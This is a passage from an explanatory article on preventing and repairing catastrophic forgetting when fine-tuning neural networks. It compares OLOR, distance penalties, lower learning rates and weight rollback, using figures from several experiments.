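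The difference matters more with Adam, which rescales a penalty in the loss along with the rest of the gradient. OLOR applies its pull separately, so every weight in a layer moves back by the same fraction.

On PACS, a test of recognising objects in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, OLOR raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 87.8% to 94.4%, while the usual penalty gave 87.7%. The gains were much smaller for another type of network. These scores measure accuracy on the new task, so they are stronger evidence of better learning than of better retention.

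Huang and colleagues tested forgetting separately by training a model on photos, cartoons and sketches, then fine-tuning it on paintings. The model fine-tuned with OLOR kept more of its performance on the earlier image types than the one fine-tuned the ordinary way, and it also performed better on paintings. Moving the ordinary fine-tuned model back to its earlier weights in 50 small steps after training also restored its earlier performance, but Huang and colleagues didn't compare this method with OLOR at equal forgetting.

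Recent results suggest that a penalty on distance can do worse than a later rollback. In the video experiment, ordinary training with such a penalty scored 56.6% on general searches and 56.4% on the test with reversed copies. Ordinary training without the penalty, rolled back to α = 0.75, scored 57.5% and 60.5%. In the OPT experiment, a fairly strong penalty still left 0.010 nats of forgetting, and the new loss fell by only 0.569, less than after a rollback that removed all the forgetting. Neither experiment tested OLOR.

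### Is a lower learning rate enough?

For some fine-tuning runs, lowering the learning rate may make special protection and rollback unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues found a critical rate above which forgetting became severe. Below it, models could learn about as much of the new task with little or no forgetting, and smaller batches generally worked at least as well as larger ones. They found the same in a larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Most of the damage at high rates appeared in tests where the model had to write an answer, such as coding, maths and following instructions.

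*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) offers an explanation: low learning rates tend to preserve the base model's internal features even without an explicit penalty. It also finds that very long pre-training leaves models in sharper regions of the loss, where fine-tuning causes more forgetting. A learning rate that was safe for one base model may therefore be too high for one trained longer.

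Protecting a model against forgetting doesn't remove the need to choose a good learning rate. Marek and colleagues found that the learning rate affected forgetting even when the model had enough capacity and training penalized changes to its predictions on old data.

But a low learning rate can leave a model undertrained. In *A Deafening Silence*, a constant low rate removed all of the forgetting in an OLMo model learning Korean, but it also removed 53% of the new learning. That rate was about a thirtieth of the normal one, so a rate in between might have worked better. More training can help make up for a low rate, though Joshi and colleagues found only a marginal gain from a third pass through the data.

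In the video experiment, training at a fifth of the normal learning rate gave 56.1% on general searches and 57.6% with reversed copies. Rolling back the ordinary model to α = 0.75 did better on both, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the slower run also used a version of the pair loss. A low learning rate is easy to try first, and comparisons with rollback should use a well-chosen one, because otherwise rollback may get credit for repairing damage that a lower rate would have avoided.

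### The practical case for repair

Developers can prevent forgetting only before or during training. Many start from a fine-tuned model that someone else released, and lack the training data, code or money to repeat the run. If the base weights are also available, these developers can apply a uniform rollback, which needs only the two sets of weights, although choosing α well requires some tests.

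Repair also helps when a developer discovers the damage late. A team that trained a model on medical questions may not have thought to protect the model's coding ability or its refusal of harmful requests. After finding the problem in tests, the team can try several values of α in an afternoon, whereas each new protection setting would require another training run.

A rollback is easy to reverse as long as the developer keeps both sets of weights. One customer could use the full update for a specialised task while another uses half of it for more general work. With LoRA, switching between them only requires changing the scale of the stored update.

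A developer who controls the training run can use both approaches. Raising ε for the output embeddings takes no extra computation or memory, and the developer can still apply a rollback afterwards. In the OPT experiment, the models that learned the most at zero forgetting were both constrained during training and rolled back at the end.
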